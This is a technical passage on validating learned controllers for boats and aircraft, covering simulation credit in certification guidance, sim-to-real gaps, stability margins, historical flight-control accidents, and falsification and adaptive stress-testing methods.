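The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed conditions for vertical take-off aircraft in its *Fifth Publication of Proposed Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2025). The applicant should run a subset of the tests, large enough to cover the full functionality, both in the simulator and on the real aircraft, and compare the results. For failures that are too dangerous to test in flight, the applicant should still validate the underlying model with flight data, and can add a partial flight demonstration where relevant. If the design changes after testing has begun, the applicant should assess whether to repeat or add tests. A developer who retrained a learned controller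 partway through testing would have to make that assessment for the whole test campaign.

EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has followed with ED-342, an industry standard on handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can control the aircraft. It released a draft for comment in March 2026 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-342*, 2026) and announced the finished document in September (EUROCAE, *New Publication*, 2026). According to EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026), simulated flights with a pilot at the controls can replace some or all of the flight tests for certain scenarios. These include equipment failures, disturbed air and flight outside the normal envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres for ordinary operation), which are close to the conditions in which rare failures occur. Because ED-342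 focuses on a human pilot, it does not settle how much credit to give a simulation in which a learned controller flies alone.

SAE's *ARP7094 Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) requires separate substantiation if an applicant wants to certify an aircraft using a simulator that is already qualified for pilot training. Pilots can learn the right habits in a simulator with errors that would matter in a calculation of control margins.

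### From the test bench to open water

Physical testing usually begins with only part of the machine. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real components are connected to a simulation of everything else. The cargo boat's control computer and steering gear could stand in a workshop while a simulator computes the waves and the hull's motion. The simulator sends artificial sensor readings to the control computer, which commands the steering gear, and a sensor sends the measured rudder angle back to the simulator.

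Bench testing exposes slow pumps, late messages and other faults that a software model may leave out. The bench also adds delays, and EASA proposes that applicants assess them wherever timing could change the outcome. The brisk steering controller described earlier tolerates a total delay of only 2.0 seconds, so a bench that adds half a second uses up a quarter of that.

Engineers can test a scale model in real water, as naval architects do when they study capsizing in towing tanks. At one-tenth scale, the cargo boat is 3 metres long and a 4-metre wave becomes a 0.4-metre one. For the waves and the boat's motion to match those at full size, everything must happen √10, or about 3.2, times faster. A controller that moves the full-size rudder every five seconds must move the model's rudder every 1.6 seconds, and the engineers must shorten the sensor and actuator delays in the same proportion.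 They cannot scale the water's viscosity, so friction on the model's hull is proportionally too large.

With the full-size machine, testers start in easy conditions and gradually widen the range of conditions they permit. Before each step, they predict the result, choose which quantities to monitor, and set limits at which they will stop the trial. Suppose the simulator, after corrections from trials in 2-metre waves, predicts a roll of 20° in 3-metre waves. If the boat rolls 21°, the testers can prepare for 4 metres. If it rolls 29°, they should find out what the simulator lacks before continuing, even though 29° is itself harmless, because the same error could be fatal in more severe conditions. The method is slow at sea, where waves near 4 metres are rare, and it does not cover conditions in which the testers expect to lose the boat.

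Learned controllers have also flown full-size aircraft. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 in a programme on learned air combat run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controllers off. The first flights differed in some ways from the simulations but had no major problems. Over the series, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, though some of those changes may not have been corrections of simulator errors. The programme showed that such controllers can fly a real fighter, but even if the software had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without a loss would give a 95% upper bound of about 13% on the probability of loss per flight.

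### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers can measure how much of a controller's simulated performance carries over to the real machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Tracking Control of an Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on a 15-kilogram boat, 0.9 metres long and driven by four thrusters. The researchers judged detailed simulation of the water flow too slow for training, so they used a short set of equations for motion in the horizontal plane and estimated the coefficients from data. Training took around 3,000 episodes of at most 30 seconds each, or at most about 25 hours of simulated time.

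In simulation with wind, waves and current, the learned controller's tracking error was 53.33% lower than that of a model predictive controller, which uses a mathematical model of the boat to plan a short way ahead at every step. In natural water, it was 35.51% lower. The simulator correctly predicted which controller would perform better but overestimated its advantage. The ratio of the learned controller's error to the other controller's was 38% higher in the water than in the simulation.

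That is a fairly good result for a simple simulator, but it is about average tracking in a river. The equations do not include roll, so neither the simulation nor its agreement with the trials is evidence about capsizing.

### What domain randomisation establishes

Developers who cannot make a simulator accurate often use domain randomisation, which draws new values for the machine's physical properties in each training episode so that the controller cannot rely on any one set. Jiang and colleagues randomised the mass, damping, turning inertia and added mass (which represents the water that a hull has to accelerate along with itself) of their simulated vessels, along with the delay before a command takes effect. They widened the ranges as training progressed.

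The controller also learns to recognise which kind of vessel it is steering. A first network, the teacher, receives nine numbers that describe the vessel's dynamics and learns to steer with them. Because those numbers are not available on a real boat, a second network learns to infer an equivalent description from the vessel's recent movements and commands. The first phase alone took 60 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 69 days of simulated time.

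Jiang and colleagues ran the finished controller on two different real boats without retuning it. Its average position error was up to 58% lower than that of learned controllers without the adaptive part, and close to that of a model predictive controller tuned for the particular boat. This is good evidence that one controller can handle a range of vessels, including some whose dynamics the simulator reproduces only roughly.

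It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because randomisation varies the numbers in the equations but not the equations themselves. These vessels, like the one in Wang and colleagues' simulator, move only in the horizontal plane, so none of them can roll over, whatever values the program draws. A developer can add roll to the equations, but only after realising that it matters.

The ranges are also chosen for training and need not reflect how often each combination occurs in service. If 2% of the randomised episodes fail, the real failure probability might be much higher or lower. To estimate it, testers would have to weight those episodes by realistic probabilities, which again requires the joint model of conditions and raises the same problem with its tail. Training on randomised vessels also still maximises an average reward, which can hide failures on one uncommon combination,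 such as a heavy load with slow steering gear.

### Combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones

Physical trials are trustworthy but scarce, while simulated ones are plentiful but biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines them through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for supplementing a small set of real measurements with many predictions. The procedure, called SureSim, draws a large set of test environments and picks *n* of them at random for real trials. Each of these gets a matching simulated trial, and the remaining *N* environments get a simulated trial only. If *Y* is a real result and *f* a simulated one, the basic estimate of real performance is

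(average of *f* over the *N* simulated trials) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* pairs).

The second term measures the simulator's bias and removes it.

Suppose the cargo boat safely completes 96% of 2,000 simulated passages. A further 50 passages are each run both at sea and in the simulator. The boat completes 48 of them in simulation and 45 at sea, and the three that differ all succeeded only in simulation. The correction is −3/50, or −6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 96% to 90%. The sea trials alone also give 90%, but with a standard error of 4.2 points. Adding the simulations reduces the standard error to 3.4 points. Sea trials alone would need about 78 passages to reach that precision.

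The gain depends on the simulator failing in the same passages as the real boat. If its failures were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error in this example would rise to 5.1 points, and the testers would do better to ignore the simulator. Testers also have to recreate each real environment in the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same method to robots that handle objects, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. At sea, testers would have to reconstruct the waves that the boat met, which is harder. An imperfect reconstruction leaves the correction valid but makes it less precise.

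A controller gets extra chances to pass when testers check the results after every trial. Chen and Weng (2026) address this problem in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* by combining simulators with a technique based on betting. To test the claim that a controller's success rate is at most 95%, a tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 95%. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

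A tester who bets everything on success each time reaches 20 units after 59 clean trials, but loses it all with a single failure. A tester who bets half the money each time needs 116 clean trials, and a failure adds about 27 more. Chen and Weng demonstrate their version on synthetic examples, so its value in real test programmes is still uncertain.

These methods estimate average performance and help far less with rare failures. If all 50 paired passages end safely both at sea and in the simulator, the simulator might still miss a kind of failure that occurs in up to 5.8% of real passages, the 95% upper bound after 50 trials without a disagreement. More safe passages in the simulator alone do not lower that bound. To justify a lower one without more sea trials, testers have to argue from physics that the simulator includes every important kind of failure.

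Choosing environments at random is just as important. If the crew takes the boat out only on calm days, the pairs measure the simulator's bias on calm days, and the corrected estimate applies that same bias to storms. When random choice is unsafe, testers can limit the claim to the conditions in which they sailed.

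## Stability margins and how to measure them in a learned controller

If a control loop is linear, meaning that doubling every input doubles every response, engineers can calculate its stability margin from a few measurements. A loop with a neural network in it is not linear, so they have to use substitutes.

### Gain, phase and delay

Suppose engineers cut the boat's steering loop at the rudder command and feed in a sine wave. The rudder swings, the heading follows, and the controller computes a correction, which in a linear loop is a sine wave of the same frequency. The loop gain at that frequency is the correction's amplitude divided by the original wave's amplitude. The phase lag is the correction's delay, expressed as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. A correction should oppose the error, but one that arrives 180° late reinforces it. If the correction also has the same amplitude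 as the original wave, the oscillation sustains itself once the engineers reconnect the loop.

The margins measure the distance from that point:

- Gain margin: the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers usually convert it to decibels, 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.
- Phase margin: the extra lag that makes the loop unstable. It applies at the crossover frequency, where the loop gain is exactly 1.
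- Delay margin: the extra delay that produces this lag, equal to the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency in radians per second.

Some loops also become unstable if the gain falls too far, so they have a lower gain margin as well as an upper one. This is typical of machines that need constant correction to stay upright.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45° as typical requirements. The current standard for piloted military aircraft, SAE's AS94900 (*Aerospace – Flight Control Systems*), has a table of gain and phase margin requirements. It replaced the US military specification *MIL-DTL-9490E* (EverySpec, 2008).

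Without delay, the simplified steering loop described earlier has a phase margin of 90° and a crossover frequency of *k*, so its delay margin is π/2 divided by *k*, which is the limit given earlier. With one second of delay in the loop, the brisk controller has a gain margin of 5.9 dB and a phase margin of 44°, just short of the aircraft requirement. The gentle controller has margins of 17.9 dB and 79°.

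Two loops that both cross over at 5 radians per second can tolerate very different delays. A loop with a phase margin of 45° (0.785 radians) tolerates 0.785/5 = 0.157 seconds of extra delay, while one with a phase margin of 10° tolerates only 0.035 seconds. Both may follow a slowly changing course equally well, because slow tracking depends on the loop gain far below crossover. They respond differently to disturbances near the crossover frequency, which here repeat about every 1.3 seconds. At crossover, the loop multiplies a disturbance by 1/(2 sin(*φ*/2)), where *φ* is the phase margin. This factor is 1.3 for the 45° loop and 5.7 for the 10° loop. A calm test contains few such disturbances, so the two loops will perform almost alike in it.

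A good phase margin doesn't guarantee a good delay margin. At a crossover frequency of 50 radians per second, a 45° phase margin gives a delay margin of only 0.016 seconds. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, suggests a delay margin of around 10% of the rise time, the time the machine takes to complete most of a commanded change. He also points out that engineers can test the delay margin of any control loop by adding delay at its input.

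### Why a neural network has no single margin

In a linear controller, one extra degree of heading error always produces the same extra rudder. Suppose a network has learned to command a rudder angle of 20° × tanh(*e*/10°) for a heading error *e*. Near zero error, each extra degree adds 2° of rudder. At an error of 10° it adds 0.84°, and at 30° only 0.02°. The loop gain for small corrections therefore varies a hundredfold within one controller, which changes every stability margin.

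The slope of a real network is less regular than this formula. Training shapes the network's output only in the situations it covers, so the slope can differ sharply between a half-loaded boat and a fully loaded one. The boat's response also varies, because the force on a rudder grows roughly with the square of the water speed. Doubling the speed therefore raises the loop gain by about 12 dB, twice the customary gain margin.

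Most of the substitutes approximate the loop with linear models. The exception is to disturb the full simulation directly.

### Linearising at many operating points

For this method, engineers need the network, a model of the boat and a list of operating points, such as combinations of speed, load and course. At each point they find a steady state, change each quantity slightly and record how the boat and the network respond. The slopes of these responses define a linear loop, and the engineers calculate the usual margins for it. The output is a map showing where the margins are smallest.

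The map covers only small motions around steady states. It does not cover a rudder at its limit, and it can miss a weak point between two grid points. A boat in following seas may also never settle into a steady state. Many networks consist of linear pieces, so the calculated slope is exact, but it may hold only for a tiny range of inputs. The method fails for decision trees, such as those that König and colleagues tried to verify on CartPole, because a tree's output jumps between constant values and its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere.

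Engineers without a usable model can measure the frequency response by shaking the real machine with sine waves. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) reports such an analysis of a network trained to imitate a manufacturer's controller for a magnetically levitated platform. Both controllers showed little phase lag below 1 Hz. At higher frequencies the original generally performed better, and the network was slightly less robust overall. This result is encouraging because the network's training included no sine-wave disturbances. But a non-linear loop may respond differently to a larger wave, so each measurement applies only to the amplitude tested.

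### Disk margins

Gain and phase margins each measure how much one quantity can change before the loop becomes unstable, while the other stays fixed. In a real boat, a heavier load and a slower pump change both together. Seiler and colleagues describe a loop with a phase margin of 45° that tolerates any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 times its design value, yet becomes unstable after small simultaneous changes in gain and phase. They warn that automated design can improve both classical margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes. Reinforcement learning also searches automatically through a very large class of controllers, so the warning presumably applies to it.

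A disk margin covers combined changes. Engineers multiply the loop by a complex number *f*, whose length represents a change in gain and whose angle represents a change in phase. They then find the largest disk of values around *f* = 1 for which the loop stays stable. With *L* for the loop's frequency response, the symmetric version of the margin is

*α* = 1 / max |(1 − *L*) / (2(1 + *L*))|,

where the maximum is over all frequencies. The loop tolerates gain changes between (2 − *α*)/(2 + *α*) and (2 + *α*)/(2 − *α*), as well as every combination of gain and phase inside the disk.

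Seiler and colleagues analyse one loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1°. Its disk margin of 0.46 guarantees stability for gains between 0.63 and 1.59, or for 25.8° of lag at the design gain. On the edge of the disk, they find that about 23% more gain combined with 23° of lag destabilises the loop. Engineers can put this combination into a detailed simulation to see what happens beyond the linear model.

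The method also extends to several control channels, which matters for a boat with both a rudder and a bow thruster. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs. If only one input changes, the satellite stays stable at any positive gain. If the inputs have gains *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, however, stability requires

101 *f*<sub>1</sub> *f*<sub>2</sub> − 100 (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>) + 100 > 0.

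At the design values of 1 and 1, the left side is 1. At 0.9 and 1.1, it is −0.01, so two 10% errors in opposite directions make the satellite unstable, which would not have been detected by testing one channel at a time.

Engineers still have to linearise the network to calculate a disk margin for a learned controller, so the result can miss the same problems in large motions. It can also be pessimistic, because the worst combination of gain and phase changes in the disk may be impossible on the real boat.

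### Injecting gain and delay into the simulation

Engineers can avoid linearising by altering the rudder commands in the full simulation until the controller fails. They need only the simulator, the controller and a definition of failure, such as a roll beyond 50° or a heading oscillation that has not died down after two minutes. They multiply each command by a chosen factor (the gain), delay it by a chosen time, and repeat the same run with larger changes. The result is a boundary between the combinations of gain and delay that cause failure and those that do not.

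If the boat survives with no added delay and fails with 8 seconds, halving the interval ten times locates the limit to within 0.01 seconds. Doing this for 500 sea states takes only about 5,000 runs. A longer delay is not always worse, so the engineers should test a few evenly spaced delays before halving the interval. They should also lower the gain, since some loops fail when it falls.

These sweeps include the network's full behaviour, the waves and the actuator limits, so they are the most direct measurement for a learned controller. But each result applies only to the runs the engineers chose. Just beyond the stability limit, an oscillation may grow so slowly that a short run ends before anything goes wrong. The simulator's errors also carry over into the measured margins. If its steering gear is half a second faster than the real one, every delay margin comes out half a second too large.

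### Worst-case analysis over uncertain parameters

Engineers often know the range of a physical quantity but not its exact value. Suppose the brisk steering loop, with *k* = 0.8 per second, has a delay of 1 second that could rise to 1.5, and the rudder may be up to 30% more effective than assumed. The loop is stable as long as the actual gain times the delay is below 1.57. This product is 1.04 with the stronger rudder alone, 1.2 with the longer delay alone, and 1.56 with both, which is less than 1% below the limit.

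With ten uncertain quantities there are already 1,024 combinations of extreme values, and the worst combination may lie somewhere between the extremes. The structured singular value, written *μ*, handles this for linear models. Engineers separate the known part of the loop, *M*, from the uncertain quantities, which they collect in a matrix Δ and scale so that a size of 1 covers the stated ranges. At each frequency,

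*μ*(*M*) = 1 / min{size of Δ : det(*I* − *M*Δ) = 0}.

The determinant is zero when the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency. If the largest *μ* is 0.8, the loop stays stable even if every range is 1.25 times as wide as stated. If the largest *μ* is 1.6, some combination of values makes the loop unstable even if every range is only 63% as wide as stated.

Computing *μ* exactly is difficult, but Seiler and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for upper and lower bounds. An upper bound below 1 guarantees stability for the model. The guarantee does not cover a parameter the engineers forgot or a range they set too narrow, and it does not account for how likely each combination of parameter values is.

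Seiler and colleagues mention integral quadratic constraints, a more general framework that can also assess non-linear parts of a loop. Another option is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability over a whole region. Neither replaces the righting-arm curve, which naval architects use to judge how far a hull can heel before it stops returning upright.

### Saturation and rate limits

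Every actuator has a maximum deflection and a maximum speed. When a rudder reaches its maximum deflection, the actuator is saturated, and a larger command has no further effect. A boat that is stable without steering may recover by itself, but a machine that needs constant correction is out of control until the command falls back within the limit.

A rate limit adds lag, and the amount depends on the size of the motion. A sine-wave command of amplitude *A* and frequency *ω* requires a top speed of *Aω*. If the actuator's limit *R* is far below that, the actuator moves back and forth at constant speed, always behind the command. The lag is then

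arccos(π*R* / (2*Aω*)).

An actuator limited to 26° per second adds no lag when the command oscillates at 5 radians per second with an amplitude of 4°, because following it requires at most 20° per second. At an amplitude of 10°, the rate limit adds 35° of lag, and at 15° it adds 57°, more than the customary phase margin of 45°. With the 15° command, the surface also moves only about 8° to either side. This reduction in gain can help a machine that is stable by itself, but not one that depends on large corrections.

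A small loss of margin can turn into a sudden loss of control. Extra delay makes the machine oscillate, and the controller responds with larger commands. Once these exceed the actuator's rate limit, the actuator lags further behind and the oscillation grows. Linearised margins cannot show this because they apply only to motions small enough to stay within the limits. A simulation shows it only if the manoeuvres are large enough to reach those limits.

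### The X-15 and the Gripen

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew higher than 100 kilometres. Its control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of a flight and a strong effect on the way down, so no fixed gain suited the whole flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its own gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold the gain at that level. The aircraft therefore had almost no gain margin when the controller worked as intended.

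Engineers flew a prototype of the controller on another aircraft, an F-101, then connected the hardware to a simulator with full-size cables, linkages and actuators. There they found that looseness in the linkages could let the gain drift above its stable limit. Before the first flight they also had to add a filter to avoid shaking the tail at its natural frequency. The filter introduced enough lag to cause new oscillations, so they lowered the gain range.

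The simulator also showed the effect of the rate limit. The aircraft followed a small roll command well, but a large one drove the tail surfaces to their maximum speed of 26° per second, and the aircraft stopped following the command. The surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large demand in pitch could leave nothing for roll. This happened briefly on two flights. One incident began with what NASA calls a "rather modest" pitch command. The pitch gain was far above its stable limit, and the large signals masked the oscillation that should have made the controller reduce the gain.

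The controller's last flight, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot and destroyed the aircraft. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the trouble began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment. The aircraft entered a spin at high altitude and recovered, but the controller's oscillation then saturated the tail surfaces. Without effective damping, the motions continued until the forces broke the airframe. The controller had flown 64 times before without losing the aircraft. Counting those flights as trials gives a 95% upper bound of 4.6% on the probability of losing the aircraft per flight, which is a weak guarantee.

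The X-15 accident had other causes besides lack of margin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also identify oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) examines how the crew and the automation contributed together. For the control part, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the abnormal behaviour with a non-linear aircraft model and a detailed model of the controller, though they already knew which flight to reproduce.

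Two Swedish JAS 39 Gripens, fighters that are unstable in pitch without their flight computers, crashed after similar oscillations. The first prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on its sixth flight. In August 1993, after about three years of further flying with revised control software, another Gripen crashed during a display over Stockholm. Large, rapid stick movements had driven its control surfaces to their rate limit. Engineers had designed the Gripen's controller by conventional methods, so this kind of failure is not specific to learned controllers.

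### Margins measured in reinforcement-learned controllers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) measured stability margins for controllers trained with DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2. It compared these controllers with LQI, a classical controller that engineers calculate from a linear model. All five optimised the same formula, which penalised tracking error and control effort but contained no term for robustness.

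| Simulated task | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, learned | Delay margin, LQI | Delay margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 40.0 dB | 1.8–2.5 dB | 1.70 s | 0.70–1.61 s |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 21.2 dB | 1.4–2.9 dB | 0.17 s | 0.25–0.52 s |
| Heading of an underwater vehicle | 25.3 dB | 13.3–16.5 dB | 0.69 s | 0.32–0.42 s |

On the reactor, all four learned controllers had lower squared tracking error than LQI (50–60% of its value), but a gain increase of 23–33% was enough to destabilise them. On the spring task, every learned controller tolerated more delay than LQI but also reacted more slowly. The learned controllers met the 6 dB requirement only on the underwater vehicle. These figures need some caution because Agyei and colleagues define the margins with the formulas for linear loops and give one value per method, without the spread between training runs.

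They then tested the underwater vehicle under harsher conditions, with a larger turn, limits on the rudder's angle and speed, and dynamics that the controllers' models had left out. TD3's gain margin fell from 15.9 to 3.2 dB and its delay margin from 0.32 to 0.11 seconds, less than 10% of its rise time. PPO had the largest margins, at 7.6 dB and 0.37 seconds. All four learned controllers still reached the new heading, but LQI, which had started with the largest margins, went into growing oscillations.

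Agyei and colleagues attribute this to windup, in which a controller keeps adding up an error that its saturated actuator cannot correct. The added dynamics alone are unlikely to be the cause, because for slow motions they amount to a delay of about 0.05 seconds, far less than LQI's margin of 0.69. The test is therefore good evidence that linear margins can miss the effects of saturation, but weaker evidence that learned controllers are safer, because engineers normally add windup protection to classical controllers.

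With sensor noise and a disturbance, but without the added limits, the learned controllers' total rudder movement was also more than 11 times that of LQI. On a real vehicle, this would wear the steering gear and use up part of its available speed.

A robustness figure from a linear model does not automatically apply to a learned controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) compares a DDPG controller with classical ones at several delays. It uses the ν-gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how far each delay moves the plant from a benchmark without delay. For the stable plant, the gap is 0.11 at 5 seconds, 0.63 at 50 and 0.81 at 100. The benchmark's robustness value of 0.79 is larger than the gap at 50 seconds, but this does not establish that the DDPG controller is safe at that delay. The paper explicitly does not treat 0.79 as a certified margin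 for that controller, because the underlying theorem requires a verified margin for the particular linear controller in the loop.

### Training with delay and noise

Developers often add delay and sensor noise during training to try to widen the margins. Agyei and colleagues credit random training conditions for their controllers' resilience, but they did not train matching controllers without the randomization, so their results cannot show how much it helped.

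The simplified steering loop gives an idea of the benefit and the cost. With a delay of *τ*, its mean squared heading error becomes

(*q* / (2*k*) + *k r* / 2) × (1 + sin *kτ*) / cos *kτ*.

With *q* = 0.16 and *r* = 1 as before, training without delay should favour *k* = 0.4, which has an error of 0.40 and tolerates 3.9 seconds of delay. If every training episode includes a delay of 1 second, the best value is about 0.29. That controller tolerates 5.4 seconds in total, and its error without delay is 0.42, about 5% higher. Doubling the compass noise in training, instead of adding delay, similarly lowers the best *k* to 0.28, which raises the tolerated delay to 5.6 seconds and the error under the original noise by 6%.

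A neural network can handle delay in ways that a single gain cannot. If the delay is the same in every training episode, a network with memory can learn to predict the boat's motion over exactly that time. A Smith predictor does this by design, using a model of the machine. The network may then steer very well at the trained delay but tolerate little change in it. Varying the delay between episodes makes this less likely, but developers still need to test the finished controller across a range of delays to measure its margin.

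## Searching for failures with falsification and adaptive stress testing

When engineers measure a margin, they choose a run and increase the delay or gain until the controller fails. A falsification tool automatically searches for waves, gusts and sensor errors that make the boat break a stated requirement. To do better than random guessing, it needs a score of how close each safe run came to failure.

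### Turning a requirement into a number

Suppose the cargo boat's roll must never exceed 40° during a ten-minute passage. If *φ*(*t*) is the roll angle at time *t*, the robustness value of a run is

*ρ* = min (40° − |*φ*(*t*)|),

where the minimum is over all times in the run. A run with a maximum roll of 33° scores 7°, and one that reaches 43° scores −3°. Two safe runs with maximum rolls of 10° and 39° would get the same result in a pass-or-fail test, but their robustness values of 30° and 1° show which one is worth varying.

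Many requirements include a deadline. Engineers write these in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. G<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> means "at all times from *a* to *b*", and F<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> means "at some time from *a* to *b*". Suppose that whenever the heading error *e* exceeds 20°, the boat must bring it down to 5° within 30 seconds:

G<sub>[0,570]</sub> ( |*e*| ≤ 20° or F<sub>[0,30]</sub> |*e*| ≤ 5° ).

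The formula determines the score. "And" and "at all times" take the minimum of the scores they combine, while "or" and "at some time" take the maximum. If the error reaches 26° and falls no lower than 8° in the next 30 seconds, the first part scores 20 − 26 = −6 and the second scores 5 − 8 = −3. The larger score is −3, so the boat has broken the requirement by at least 3°.

The score depends heavily on the exact wording of the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle only at the start, the speed peaks at 119.6 within that period and the run scores +0.4, although the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds and the run scores −0.2.

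Combining quantities with different units can mislead the search. If the boat must keep its roll below 40° and stay within 500 metres of its track, the minimum compares degrees with metres. The roll part never scores above 40, so the distance has no effect until the boat is at least 460 metres off track. Dividing each part by its range would help, but Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the ranges in advance.

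### The search loop

A falsification tool repeats four steps:

1. Propose a sequence of disturbances.
2. Simulate the boat under that sequence.
3. Compute the robustness value.
4. Use the result to choose the next proposal, and stop if the value is negative.

To keep the search manageable, tools usually choose the disturbance at a few control points and interpolate between them. For the simulated car, seven throttle values and three brake values describe a 50-second run, so the tool searches over ten numbers. But with throttle points eight seconds apart, it can't produce a two-second burst of throttle.

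Tools differ mainly in the fourth step, which random search skips. Random search needs only a simulator and a pass-or-fail result, and it can't get stuck, but it doesn't use near misses to decide what to try next. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) reports two billion random simulations of a lunar lander, which took 520 days of computing. The estimated failure probability was 5.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about one failure for every 11 hours of computing.

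Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of an untried sequence, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The tool then tries a sequence that could plausibly score very low. This method makes good use of few runs, so it suits slow simulators. It stalls when the disturbance has hundreds of dimensions, because a few hundred runs cover little of so large a space. It also stalls when the score jumps between neighbouring sequences.

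Evolutionary search keeps a population of sequences, combines the lowest-scoring ones and changes them at random. It handles jumps in the score better but typically needs more simulations. It stalls when the whole population gathers around a near miss that no small change turns into a failure. Simulated annealing, a related method that varies one sequence at a time, can escape by sometimes accepting a worse score. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the probability of accepting a score increase of Δ is exp(−*β*Δ), so with *β* = 1 the search accepts a run that scores 2° worse about 14% of the time.

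A reinforcement-learning adversary is a program that learns to choose each disturbance in response to the boat's current motion. It helps with long runs because it learns a rule that it can reuse at every step, while the other methods search over whole sequences of disturbances, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run. However, according to Corso and colleagues, reinforcement-learning methods usually need access to the simulator's state, and their training can be wasteful and brittle.

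### The 2026 falsification competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category, in which eight tools took part. The rules called for ten runs per requirement, each with at most 1,500 simulations. The table gives the number of runs in which random search and three of the tools each found a violation of a requirement. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the requirement with an evolutionary method, CRLFal is a reinforcement-learning adversary, and ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation.

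| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Gap in a line of five cars, version CC4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gap in a line of five cars, version CC5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neural network settles a levitating magnet, 3% tolerance | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
| The same with 4% tolerance | 0 | 9 | – | 0 |
| Neural network holds a condenser's pressure | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

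The magnet's requirement, like the boat's, sets a deadline. If the magnet's position error exceeds the tolerance, the error must fall back within it in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. Random search found a violation of the 3% version after 39 simulations on average. It found no violation of the 4% version in 15,000 simulations, so a tester who used only random search might have approved the network. ForeSee found violations of the 4% version in nine runs out of ten.

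Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner, and the test conditions were too uneven to justify naming one. The ConBO-LS team reused its 2025 results and split a budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements. The team behind another tool, ATheNA, reverse-engineered each model to write hints for the search. Random search also succeeded in every run on more than half of the requirements with freely chosen input signals, so many of these requirements hardly test a search method. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) leaves out benchmarks where random search found a failure within 75 simulations more than half the time.

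Language models are the newest kind of search tool. The LLM-Falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gives a language model the requirement, the signal names and the results so far, and asks it for the next input. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP requirements. Signal names can help the search, since a model given "throttle" and "speed" can guess that full throttle makes a car go fast. GLLMPro, a competition entry that uses GPT-5, violated the speed requirement on its first simulation in all ten runs. On CC5, where the names help less, it succeeded in seven runs and needed 251 simulations on average, while random search succeeded in all ten and needed 37. These benchmarks have also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, so a new hull in following seas would be a harder test.

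### Rewarding likely failures

A search that only minimises the robustness value tends towards extreme conditions. A 30-metre wave would capsize the cargo boat under any controller, so finding it teaches the designers nothing. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, make the same point about an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment. Their method is a form of most-likely failure analysis, with a reinforcement-learning adversary that receives these rewards:

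- At each step before the end, log *p*(*x* | *s*), where *p* is the probability density of the disturbance *x* when the simulation is in state *s*.
- At the end of a run with a failure, a large constant *R<sub>E</sub>*.
- At the end of a run without one, −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, such as the number of degrees by which the roll stayed below 40°.

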